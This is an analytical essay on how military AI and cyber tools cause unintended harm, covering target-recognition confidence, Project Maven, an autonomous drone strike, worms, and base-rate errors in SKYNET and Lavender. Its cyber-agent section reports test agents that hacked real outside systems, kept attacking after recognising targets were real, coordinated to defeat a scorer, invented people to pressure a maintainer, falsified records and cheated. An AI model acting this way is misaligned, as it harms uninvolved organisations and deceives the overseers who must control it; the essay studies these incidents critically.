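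The obvious remedy is more data. When real images are scarce, engineers use the ones they have to make artificial images, which can show angles and weather that no camera has recorded. But someone has to decide what to put in the artificial images, so they help much less with a vehicle or disguise that nobody has thought of.

### High confidence in wrong answers

A confidence score of 0.94 means that the software is right 94 times in 100 only if engineers have checked the scores against results, and only for images like the ones they used for the check. Because the score looks like a probability, an operator will naturally read it that way even without such a check.

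The arithmetic in a common design shows why. The model gives each category it knows a raw number, which is higher for a better fit. To turn these into scores that add up to 1, the software raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the total. Suppose a model knows only tanks, lorries and cars. It gives a clear picture of a tank raw numbers of 4, 1 and 0, and a picture of a snow-covered greenhouse 1, −2 and −3.

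| Image | Raw numbers (tank, lorry, car) | After raising e to each | Score for "tank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 4, 1, 0 | 54.60, 2.72, 1.00 | 54.60 ÷ 58.32 = 0.94 |
| Greenhouse | 1, −2, −3 | 2.72, 0.14, 0.05 | 2.72 ÷ 2.90 = 0.94 |

The greenhouse fits every category worse than the tank picture does, yet it gets exactly the same score because the score depends only on the gaps between the raw numbers. A greenhouse that looks slightly more like a tank than a lorry or a car can therefore still get a high score as a tank. Engineers can add a "none of these" category and fill it with pictures of greenhouses, hay bales and sheds, which helps with similar objects. They can also program the weapon to break off when an image looks unlike anything in its training data, though it will then miss more real targets.

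In 2021, the US Air Force found that an experimental target-recognition program was much less accurate than its own estimates indicated. According to Defense One, the program first used images from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant, and had to find one surface-to-surface missile. It then switched to a second sensor, which viewed the ground from almost directly overhead, and had to find several. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its accuracy at 90 per cent. He blamed the training data and thought the overconfidence was more worrying than the errors.

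A commander whose break-even point is 0.9 would expect 100 attacks at that score to hit about 90 missiles and 10 other things. If the program were only as accurate in those attacks as it was in the test, they would hit 25 missiles and 75 other things. Raising the threshold might not help, because the wrong answers may have the highest scores.

Simpson didn't say how many images there were or define "right", and the program was an experiment that is now about five years old, so it would be a mistake to apply the 25 per cent figure to weapons in use today. The case is still useful because an ordinary change, a different sensor at a different angle, was enough to make the confidence scores misleading.

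### Project Maven's record

The longest public record comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video and which has since become a platform for choosing targets. Its software marks objects for people to check, so it isn't an autonomous weapon. But its recognition task is similar to that of an autonomous weapon, and developers later adapted some of its algorithms for drones.

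Early claims about Project Maven's accuracy conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the software identified people, vehicles and buildings about 80 per cent of the time after a week of combat trials. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book on the project, Kraus (2026) writes that special operators in Somalia found the software so useless that they disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, but more than half its detections were still wrong.

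Both figures could be true, because "accuracy" can mean different things. If 50 of 1,000 images contain a tank, a program that never reports a tank is right about 950 of them, which makes it 95 per cent accurate. Readers also need to know how many targets the software missed and how many of its detections were false. Published figures rarely include both.

Human analysts did better than software in two comparisons. In October 2021, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported on a test by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in which people and software searched for targets. Bloomberg published a later comparison that also involved the corps's analysts, and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises it. Manson gave The Wire China the figures for the Philippines and Ukraine.

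| Test or deployment | Software alone | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Army test, reported in 2021 | 44% | About 85% alone, over 95% when software showed them where to look |
| Comparison published by Bloomberg | About 60% | 84% |
| The Philippines, after earlier work in deserts | 30% or lower | No figure given |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% | No figure given |

The rows don't show a trend, because the tests used different images and perhaps different definitions of success. Manson says Maven's team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The Army's figures may also understate what the software contributed, because it cut the work from more than 320 minutes to about an hour by saving analysts from searching 700 square kilometres of imagery.

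Manson told The Wire China that in Ukraine the software couldn't recognise objects in the snow, or tell a working tank from one that had lost its turret. The second error matters to an army deciding whether to attack the same tank again. The Americans gathered new satellite images, including some of the long column of Russian tanks on the way to Kyiv, and had the companies retrain their algorithms. The scores then began to recover.

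This shows that retraining can often correct for distribution shift, at least in software that runs on a server and has analysts checking its output. But retraining took time, and the need was greatest in the first days of the war. A drone can't be retrained in flight, and it has no analyst to discard its mistakes.

These figures are now old. Labelled images have also been a weak point. Some of the service members who first labelled Maven's images got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a labelling contract worth $700 million, according to The Wire China. Models trained on better labels should perform better, but no armed force seems to have published comparable percentages for its 2025 or 2026 software.

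### Drones and boats in recent trials

Most public information about newer systems comes from Manson's reporting. She told Bateman in March 2026 that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on American drones that are supposed to find and attack targets by themselves. The military began collecting a huge number of images of Chinese ships in 2023, and in the summer of 2025 officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Getting such software onto many different drones proved difficult. Algorithms arrived late, and some drone companies preferred their own.

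Some autonomous boats carry only one camera, and The Wire China reports that even a drop of sea spray can interrupt the tracking of a target. A second camera would probably help these boats more than a better model would, because no model can find a ship that isn't in the image.

Manson also reports a dangerous fault unrelated to recognition. During a trial, a vessel was towing an autonomous boat out to sea when the boat accidentally switched into autonomous mode and turned. It tipped the captain of the towing vessel into the water and started moving towards him while he struggled with a rope. The testers stopped the trial and wrote new safety procedures.

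In another case, an autonomous jet ski washed up on the Turkish coast. The CIA had smuggled rudimentary versions of these craft into Ukraine, and some people in the Pentagon worried that the discovery would expose the programme. The cause is unclear and may have been a navigation failure, an engine fault or something else. These incidents are too few to estimate a failure rate, and armed forces have reasons to keep others secret.

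### The attack in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times investigated the attack with the help of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators, who concluded that nobody was controlling the drone when it attacked. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the findings.

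The drone was a Molniya, one of a group of about six. The investigators believe that an operator programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, and that it navigated by comparing the ground below with stored terrain images. Near the station, its software was supposed to pick the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that it descended steeply towards the station and hit the neighbouring building's wall. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the explosion scattered shrapnel over the area.

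The evidence that the drones were autonomous is good but incomplete. They had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals, and none of the group was transmitting. Rzeczpospolita notes that a missing antenna doesn't prove much by itself, because a drone could fly a fixed route to fixed coordinates. The stronger evidence is an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer, a civilian product costing a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian experts say its code showed what kinds of object the software had been trained to attack. The reporters photographed these computers in the wreckage of two other drones, but the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The technical claims come from one side in the war. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind, if the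 findings hold up.

The people who chose the target seem to bear most of the responsibility for these deaths. They sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. If it had flown perfectly and hit the propane tanks, the explosion could easily have killed the same three people, and perhaps more. The operators either wanted casualties at the station or were willing to cause them, so the deaths were hardly unintended.

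Part of the event was still a malfunction. Nobody seems to have wanted the drone to hit that wall, and someone standing beside the wall may have died because the drone fell short. But the known facts suggest poor steering or a failure to detect an obstacle, and no public evidence shows that the software mistook the wall for a propane tank. A human pilot could have clipped the same building. The attack is therefore weak evidence that autonomous weapons misidentify targets, though it is much better evidence that an army is using them in a city.

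The software would more clearly have failed if the operators had sent the drone to a military fuel depot and it had picked out the tanks of a petrol station next door. Even a program that recognised every tank correctly could make this mistake, because a propane tank looks much the same whether it supplies an army or heats a school.

Ukraine has also tested fully autonomous systems against fuel storage sites and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Digital Trends. Ukraine's former defence minister said those tests killed no civilians. That claim is hard to verify because Ukraine chose the targets and can't easily inspect the places it hit.

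### Machines and frightened soldiers

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that soldiers make terrible mistakes too. A soldier at a checkpoint may have two seconds to decide whether an approaching car contains a bomb, and may die if he waits. A machine doesn't get tired, seek revenge or fear for its life. Its owner can program it to hold fire until the evidence is strong, even if some machines are lost as a result.

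I find no contradiction between that argument and poor recognition scores, because caution and recognition are different advantages.

A high confidence threshold for attacking reduces wrongful attacks even when the software identifies targets no better than a person, provided that its confidence scores reflect how often it is right. But the weapon's owner chooses the threshold, and an army that is short of drones or desperate to stop an advance may set it low.

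Some supporters go further. One member of Maven's team, who had seen American forces fire on their own side in 2011, argued to Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot. "The machine can't be worse than a human," he claimed, according to Kraus. The Army and Bloomberg comparisons contradict this, since the software did worse than the analysts in both. But during a live raid, a Maven algorithm detected somebody hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

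The comparisons are inconclusive because they used analysts at desks, not frightened soldiers, and the software is now several years old. People and software together did best in the Army's test, scoring over 95 per cent. This is a stronger argument for giving soldiers better software than for removing them, although having a person present doesn't always prevent mistakes. In 2003, for example, American Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft.

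A fair test would give soldiers and weapons the same scenes, the same information and the same time to decide. The soldiers would be tired and under pressure, and the scenes would include snow, smoke, decoys and unfamiliar vehicles. The testers would count missed targets and false positives separately for each setting, because a good average can hide very poor results in one of them. They would also compare the weapon's confidence scores with its results. Working out how many trials this would take is a separate, large problem.

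Past mistakes could supply some of the scenes. In 2021 an American drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul, and a member of Maven's team later claimed that its software would have saved them. The Pentagon could check such claims by running current software on recordings of wrongful strikes. It would need to include justified strikes too, because otherwise a program that rejects every target would get a perfect score.

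Where jamming has cut the radio link, the alternative to an autonomous drone may be an artillery barrage, which can't recognise what it hits, or no attack at all, rather than a soldier. The drone could easily be more discriminating than the barrage, but it can't harm fewer civilians than not attacking would.

The number of wrong targets hit also depends on how many attacks are made. Kraus notes that more efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk. If soldiers made 100 attacks and got 10 per cent wrong, they would hit 10 wrong targets, while autonomous weapons that made 400 attacks and got 5 per cent wrong would hit 20.

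## Cyber systems that act beyond their intended targets

A cyber tool can repeat a mistake on thousands of computers, whereas a drone that mistakes a bus for a tank destroys one bus. The mistake can spread because the networks that connect to an enemy's machines also connect to hospitals, shipping companies and the attacker's own allies. Code that copies itself can reach machines its makers never chose, and an AI agent with a legitimate task can try to complete it by breaking into systems outside the task's scope.

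Governments have very probably released self-copying code that did enormous damage, but none of the best-known examples used machine learning. The agents that went beyond their intended targets in 2026 ran on advanced AI models, but AI companies and a government laboratory, rather than any armed force, were running them in tests.

### Code that copies itself

A worm is a program that copies itself from an infected computer to others with a weakness it can exploit, then repeats the process from each of them. If each copy infects two more computers an hour, the total triples every hour. Starting from one infected computer, an operator who notices a mistake after two hours has 9 computers to clean up, compared with 59,049 after ten hours. A real worm slows down as it runs out of vulnerable machines, but by then it is far too late to recall it.

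Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was designed to damage the uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Researchers and journalists widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted responsibility. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the code spread through USB sticks and local networks. By the end of September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran.

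Stuxnet damaged far fewer systems than it infected. It checked for a particular arrangement of industrial controllers and motors, and did nothing destructive unless it found one. It may have broken about 1,000 centrifuges. Siemens, which made the controllers, heard of infections at more than a dozen other plants but no damage to their operations, so most owners paid only for the clean-up. But the check had to be very reliable. If it had wrongly found a match on one computer in 10,000, about 10 of the infected computers could have sent destructive commands to machinery that wasn't the target.

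It isn't clear that Stuxnet's wide spread was a mistake. In 2012 The New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that a programming error had let the code escape from Natanz on an engineer's computer. Security researchers have doubted this, because the infections recorded in a log inside the code began at a few other Iranian organisations, probably ones that did business with the plant. If the researchers are right, the makers may have accepted some spread in order to get the code into Natanz.

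From 12 May 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted the files on any vulnerable Windows computer it could reach and demanded $300 in Bitcoin. It spread with an exploit (a way to take advantage of a software flaw) that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had published a month earlier. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of England's health trusts, which the British government later estimated had cost the health service £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide cost range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion. The American and British governments blame North Korea.

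For the agency, this was deliberate misuse of a stolen tool, so it doesn't count as an unintended failure. The worm's makers wanted victims and apparently didn't care which. But they collected only about $140,000 and had no reliable way to tell which victims had paid, so some researchers suspect the worm escaped before it was finished.

Six weeks later, NotPetya spread using the same stolen exploit and other methods. Its makers hid it in an update to an accounting program that many firms used to file Ukrainian taxes. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. The American and British governments attribute it to Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies responsibility. Most infections were in Ukraine, and from there the code spread through multinational companies' internal networks to more than 60 countries. The shipping company Maersk put its losses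 at up to $300 million, and a former White House adviser confirmed an estimate of more than $10 billion in total losses.

Analysts disagree about how much of this Russia intended. NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft, which suggests its makers lost control of it. It seems to have spread mainly inside company networks instead of scanning the whole internet as WannaCry did, which looks like an attempt at restraint. But anyone who chose that accounting program would have known foreign firms in Ukraine used it, and some analysts think the attack was meant to frighten those firms away. The most plausible reading may be that the makers aimed at Ukraine and were indifferent to everyone else. If so, they accepted the damage abroad as a foreseeable side effect, and it was only partly an unintended failure.

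All three worms followed fixed instructions, so better machine learning wouldn't have prevented them. They still matter here because a military that puts AI into self-copying code would face the same difficulty. The check on where the code does damage has to work on every machine the code reaches.

### Agents that look for another route

An AI agent can end up on the wrong computer without copying itself. When one route to its goal fails, the agent tries another. Network barriers or written instructions limit where it may go, and if either has a gap, the next step may lead into a third party's system. This is often a specification failure, because the goal leaves out a limit that a human professional would probably have assumed.

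The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is the largest publicly documented case. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. In each task, an agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability.

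The makers of the test hadn't realised that some of its tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

OpenAI meant each of its agents to work alone and without internet access, but both kinds of isolation failed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack. Some assigned work to others, which then delegated parts of it.

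Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face, an outside company, were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and much less to steal answers. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI's scorer never made the check that the agents were trying to get around.

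The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one part of the system to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was probably out of bounds, but carried on. According to OpenAI, one agent paused for this reason, and another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. A group of agents can therefore be less cautious than its most cautious member, which matters for any military force that plans to use them in large numbers.

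The investigation has some weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published findings. But the main facts agree with OpenAI's own report, which does not make the company look good. The research model behind most of the activity was also unusual. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and never meant to release it.

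### The tests at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations in six runs. The instructions wrongly stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the test environment.

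Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That figure says little about how often an agent strays when it has the chance, because it depends on how many of the runs offered an open route to real systems. In the runs that did go wrong, three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company it had reached was real, and kept attacking.
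- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to the belief that it was in a simulation. It published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.
- A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, although it had already broken in.

Anthropic finds it somewhat reassuring that the newest model behaved best, but warns that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison. It also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a flaw in the models. That seems fair for the research model but rather generous for Opus 4.7, which continued after working out where it was.

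The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found more serious behaviour in its own work. It had deliberately given agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report*, which describes runs from late July, counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took no such actions in a total of 44 runs.

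In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close to causing harm and that an alert person prevented it.

The one-in-five rate for Mythos 5 is unreliable because the runs influenced each other. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left online.

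The instructions were part of the cause. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they couldn't, but didn't explain what agents were allowed to do on the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. But AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed, so clearer instructions would probably have reduced the problem without eliminating it.

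AISI tested this more directly in September, in a full simulation that put no real systems at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims by tampering with software they trust.

| Model | Runs with a completed out-of-scope supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
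| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still completed some attacks on targets outside that list.

These figures reflect both willingness and skill, because they count only completed attacks. The same figures would result if both models had tried in 30 per cent of runs, with GPT-6 Astra succeeding in 97 per cent of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 21 per cent. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since AISI found that GPT-6 Astra also had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned attack activity. The models may also have detected that they were in a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of the test.

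OpenAI reports the opposite trend from its own tests, in which GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but both findings could be true. A model might respect limits more often across many kinds of work and still break them more often in a difficult hacking task with its filters off. A military buyer of a cyber agent should give more weight to the hacking task.

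Unlike the older models, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission is an improvement only if a person with authority reads the request and answers it.

Milder rule-breaking is common. AISI found that every model it had checked for cheating tried to cheat in cyber tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models didn't reliably admit this when asked.

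### From commercial tests to military operations

All of these agents ran on commercial or experimental models under test. No public case seems to involve a cyber agent run by an armed force or intelligence agency. The closest is probably a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a group that the company believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about thirty organisations. This was deliberate misuse, but Anthropic also reported a malfunction, in which Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have login details that didn't work.

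The lack of reported military cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. An agency that broke into the wrong network would have strong reasons to keep it secret, and might not even know it had done so. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, and the company found it in late July only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to look.

AISI sees no clear sign of similar behaviour outside these artificial tests. This is reassuring for ordinary chatbot users but much less so for military operators, because several of the artificial conditions would be normal in an offensive cyber operation. An agency can't use an agent whose filters block hacking. It would want the agent to be persistent, and might have to give it access to the open internet. Some targets would also be too well defended to break into, and the agent would have no way of knowing this, just as the ExploitGym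 agents didn't know that their tasks were impossible.

The most encouraging behaviour in the tests came from Anthropic's research model, which stopped because it realised that its target was real. This may not carry over to military agents either, because all their targets are real. A military agent would need to recognise that it had reached the wrong target, which is considerably harder because two companies may share a data centre, and a ministry's mail server may run on the same rented machine as a charity's.

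There are also good reasons to expect armed forces to do better. A covert operation depends on not being noticed, so a sensible commander would use a few agents and watch them closely, rather than tens of thousands. Engineers could build a barrier that an agent can't change to restrict it to a list of approved addresses, and an officer could decide whether to approve any step outside the list. The agents at OpenAI were also trying to satisfy a test's scorer, which an agent in the field wouldn't have. But habits from training could persist. OpenAI found that one training run behind its research model had rewarded increasingly complex cheating, and thinks this may have contributed to the incident.

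These precautions need to be more reliable than the ones the testers used. Anthropic's partner left an internet connection open, AISI misconfigured some of its instructions, and OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, all by accident. These organisations made mistakes despite having a lot of expertise in AI. A military could make similar ones, and secrecy would make them harder for outsiders to spot.

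A straying agent can probably also get into more places than it could in July. Claude's break-ins in the spring and summer relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so the result doesn't show that they could reliably break into a real organisation with a good security team.

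Armed forces are also buying commercial models, so some military agents may use the same models as the systems in these tests. It is reasonable to expect such an agent to sometimes act beyond its assigned target. This evidence does not show how often that would happen, and the 29.2 per cent figure comes from one simulation with one set of instructions.

### Why the mistake is hard to undo

Once a worm is loose, its makers usually have no connection to most of the copies, but they can build in limits beforehand. Stuxnet's code contained a date in June 2012 after which it would stop spreading. WannaCry stopped spreading within hours by luck, because it looked up a certain web address and a British researcher registered that address without knowing that this would stop the worm. Registering the address did not recover the files that WannaCry had already encrypted.

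An agent is easier to stop, because the model normally runs on its operator's computers. AISI ended all its runs within about an hour of the alarm. But stopping an agent doesn't remove what it has left behind, which may include stolen passwords, hidden accounts and altered software on other people's machines. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left in the company's own systems and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI had full control of those systems, whereas an army whose agent had strayed into a foreign hospital's network would have to break in again to clean up, or tell the hospital.

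Stopping an agent also requires somebody to notice, which took much longer than the attacks themselves in two of the three cases.

| Who was testing | Agents' activity began | Tester identified the problem | Whether the victims had noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 July, at Hugging Face | 20 July | Yes, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July |
| Anthropic | April, in the earliest case | 24 July | No, in the two organisations it could reach |
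| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | A maintainer had refused the malicious code |

The attack that Hugging Face announced on 16 July had no public explanation until OpenAI disclosed its agents' involvement on 21 July. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. It connected the attack to its agents only after an alert about other activity in its own network. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had already traced suspicious activity to agents taking the same test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.

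### Why the mistake looks deliberate

A cyber intrusion that hits the wrong target leaves little evidence that it was a mistake, whereas investigators can measure how far a stray shell fell from the nearest military target. Stolen passwords and secret accounts look the same whether an operator ordered the break-in or an AI agent strayed into the network. Espionage and sabotage also begin in much the same way, so the victim can't easily tell what the intruder was meant to do next.

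Agents may make this worse by hiding what they did. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code in AISI's incident, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Some of the OpenAI agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. An investigator would naturally treat concealment as a sign of guilt. False records also make it harder for the agent's owner to prove that nobody gave the order.

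A government's denial that it meant to attack is weak evidence, because a guilty government would deny it too. Suppose officials find a rival's AI agent in a power company's network and think there is a 90 per cent chance that the rival sent it there on purpose. The rival then says it was an error. If the rival would always say this after a real error, and 80 per cent of the time after a deliberate attack, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls only to 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.10), or about 88 per cent. Officials have good reason to be this sceptical, because NotPetya was disguised as ordinary ransomware.

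In September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files, as Help Net Security reports. Such an intrusion is much easier to treat as an accident when the agent's owner is known and friendly, and Albanese could name an American company whose agents had already caused one well-known accident. A government that traced the same intrusion to a hostile state's cyber command would probably reach a different conclusion, which is one way a technical error could lead to escalation.

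Complete records of the agent's activity would be stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose the rival would hand them over after half of its real errors but only 5 per cent of its deliberate attacks. If it shared them, the chance that the attack was deliberate would fall from 90 per cent to 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.050), or about 47 per cent. OpenAI could give outside investigators more than a thousand transcripts because it was testing a product. An intelligence agency would be very reluctant to share its records because they would reveal its tools and its other targets.

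## Intelligence and targeting systems that pass on errors

Decision-support software, unlike a cyber agent, harms someone only when people act on its mistakes, such as a wrong name or building on a list of targets. Several people usually review the list first, but they catch fewer errors than one might expect, partly because real targets are rare among the people an agency searches, and partly because the reviewers often rely on the same information as the software.

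### Searching for rare people

Suppose an intelligence agency has phone records for 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 belong to an armed group. Its software finds 90 per cent of the members and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else. That sounds like a good detector, but most of the people it flags are innocent:

- 1,000 members × 0.90 = 900 members flagged
- 999,000 others × 0.01 = 9,990 false positives
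- 900 ÷ (900 + 9,990) = 0.083

Only about 8 per cent of the people on the list are members. The reason is the low base rate, the share of the population that really belongs to the group, which is 1 in 1,000 here. There are 999 other people for every member, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among the members. If b is the base rate, s is the share of members the software finds, and f is the share of other people it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged people who are members is:

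(s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Finding more members hardly helps. A detector that found all 1,000 would still produce 9,990 false positives, and members would make up 9 per cent of its list. Reducing f to 0.1 per cent instead would help much more, cutting the false positives to 999 and raising the members' share to 47 per cent.

The share of flagged people who are members also depends on whom the agency searches. Suppose it first narrows the million people to 10,000 who have phoned a known commander or visited a known training camp, and all 1,000 members are among them. The same software would then flag 900 members and 90 others, so 91 per cent of the people flagged would be members. This is the best reply to base-rate criticism of intelligence software, since agencies often do start from leads. But software that works well on a short list of suspects becomes very unreliable if somebody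 later runs it on a whole country.

### When a second check helps

As a safeguard, the agency could run a second test on the 10,890 people the software flags. Suppose this test also finds 90 per cent of members and wrongly flags 1 per cent of others. How much it helps depends on whether the two tests make the same mistakes.

| Second test | Members still flagged | Others still flagged | Members' share of the list |
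|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Uses the same information as the software | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Shares a tenth of the software's false positives | 810 | 1,089 | 43% |
| Fully independent | 810 | 100 | 89% |

The second row covers an analyst who opens the same phone records and agrees that they look suspicious. The third row assumes that 999 of the wrongly flagged people are, say, taxi drivers, whose movements look odd in both phone records and drone footage. The second test flags all 999 again, along with 1 per cent of the other 8,991. That fairly small overlap cuts the members' share from 89 to 43 per cent.

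Two tests are independent here if, among members and non-members separately, a person flagged by one is no more likely than others to be flagged by the other. Adding reviewers doesn't by itself make their checks independent, and two analysts with different sources may well catch more errors than ten who share one.

### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency faced the base-rate problem with SKYNET, a program that searched Pakistani mobile phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. The Intercept published slides about it in 2015, leaked by Edward Snowden. The software examined how each phone moved and how its owner used it, including overnight trips, frequent SIM card changes, and a habit of receiving calls without making any. The records covered about 55 million people.

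According to the slides, one version of the software wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of people when the agency set it to find half of the couriers. A better version lowered this to 0.008 per cent, or one person in 12,500. That rate is very low, but couriers are rare too. Their real number isn't public, but even with a generous guess of 1,000, most of the people flagged would not be couriers.

| False positive rate | Couriers found | Other people flagged | Couriers' share of the list |
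|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 500 | 99,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.008% | 500 | 4,400 | 10% |

The software's real performance was probably worse, because the agency had only seven known couriers to train and test it on. With so few cases, finding half of them is consistent with a true detection rate from about 10 to 90 per cent.

One of the highest scores went to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and often travelled to meet militants, so his phone moved much like a courier's. The slides also showed a watch-list entry describing him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. An analyst who compared the score with the watch list would have thought they confirmed each other, though both may have reflected only his reporting.

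The slides don't support a claim as strong as that of Grothoff and Porup (2016), who suggested in Ars Technica that SKYNET might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. The slides present the software as a way to find people worth investigating, and nothing in them shows that the United States attacked anyone because of a SKYNET score. A list that is 90 per cent wrong can still be useful for that purpose, as long as nobody treats it as a list of targets. But Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, had said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", so the worry had some basis.

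### Lavender's 10 per cent

The Israeli military has reportedly used its Lavender database to choose people to kill. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Before relying on it, staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were right. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

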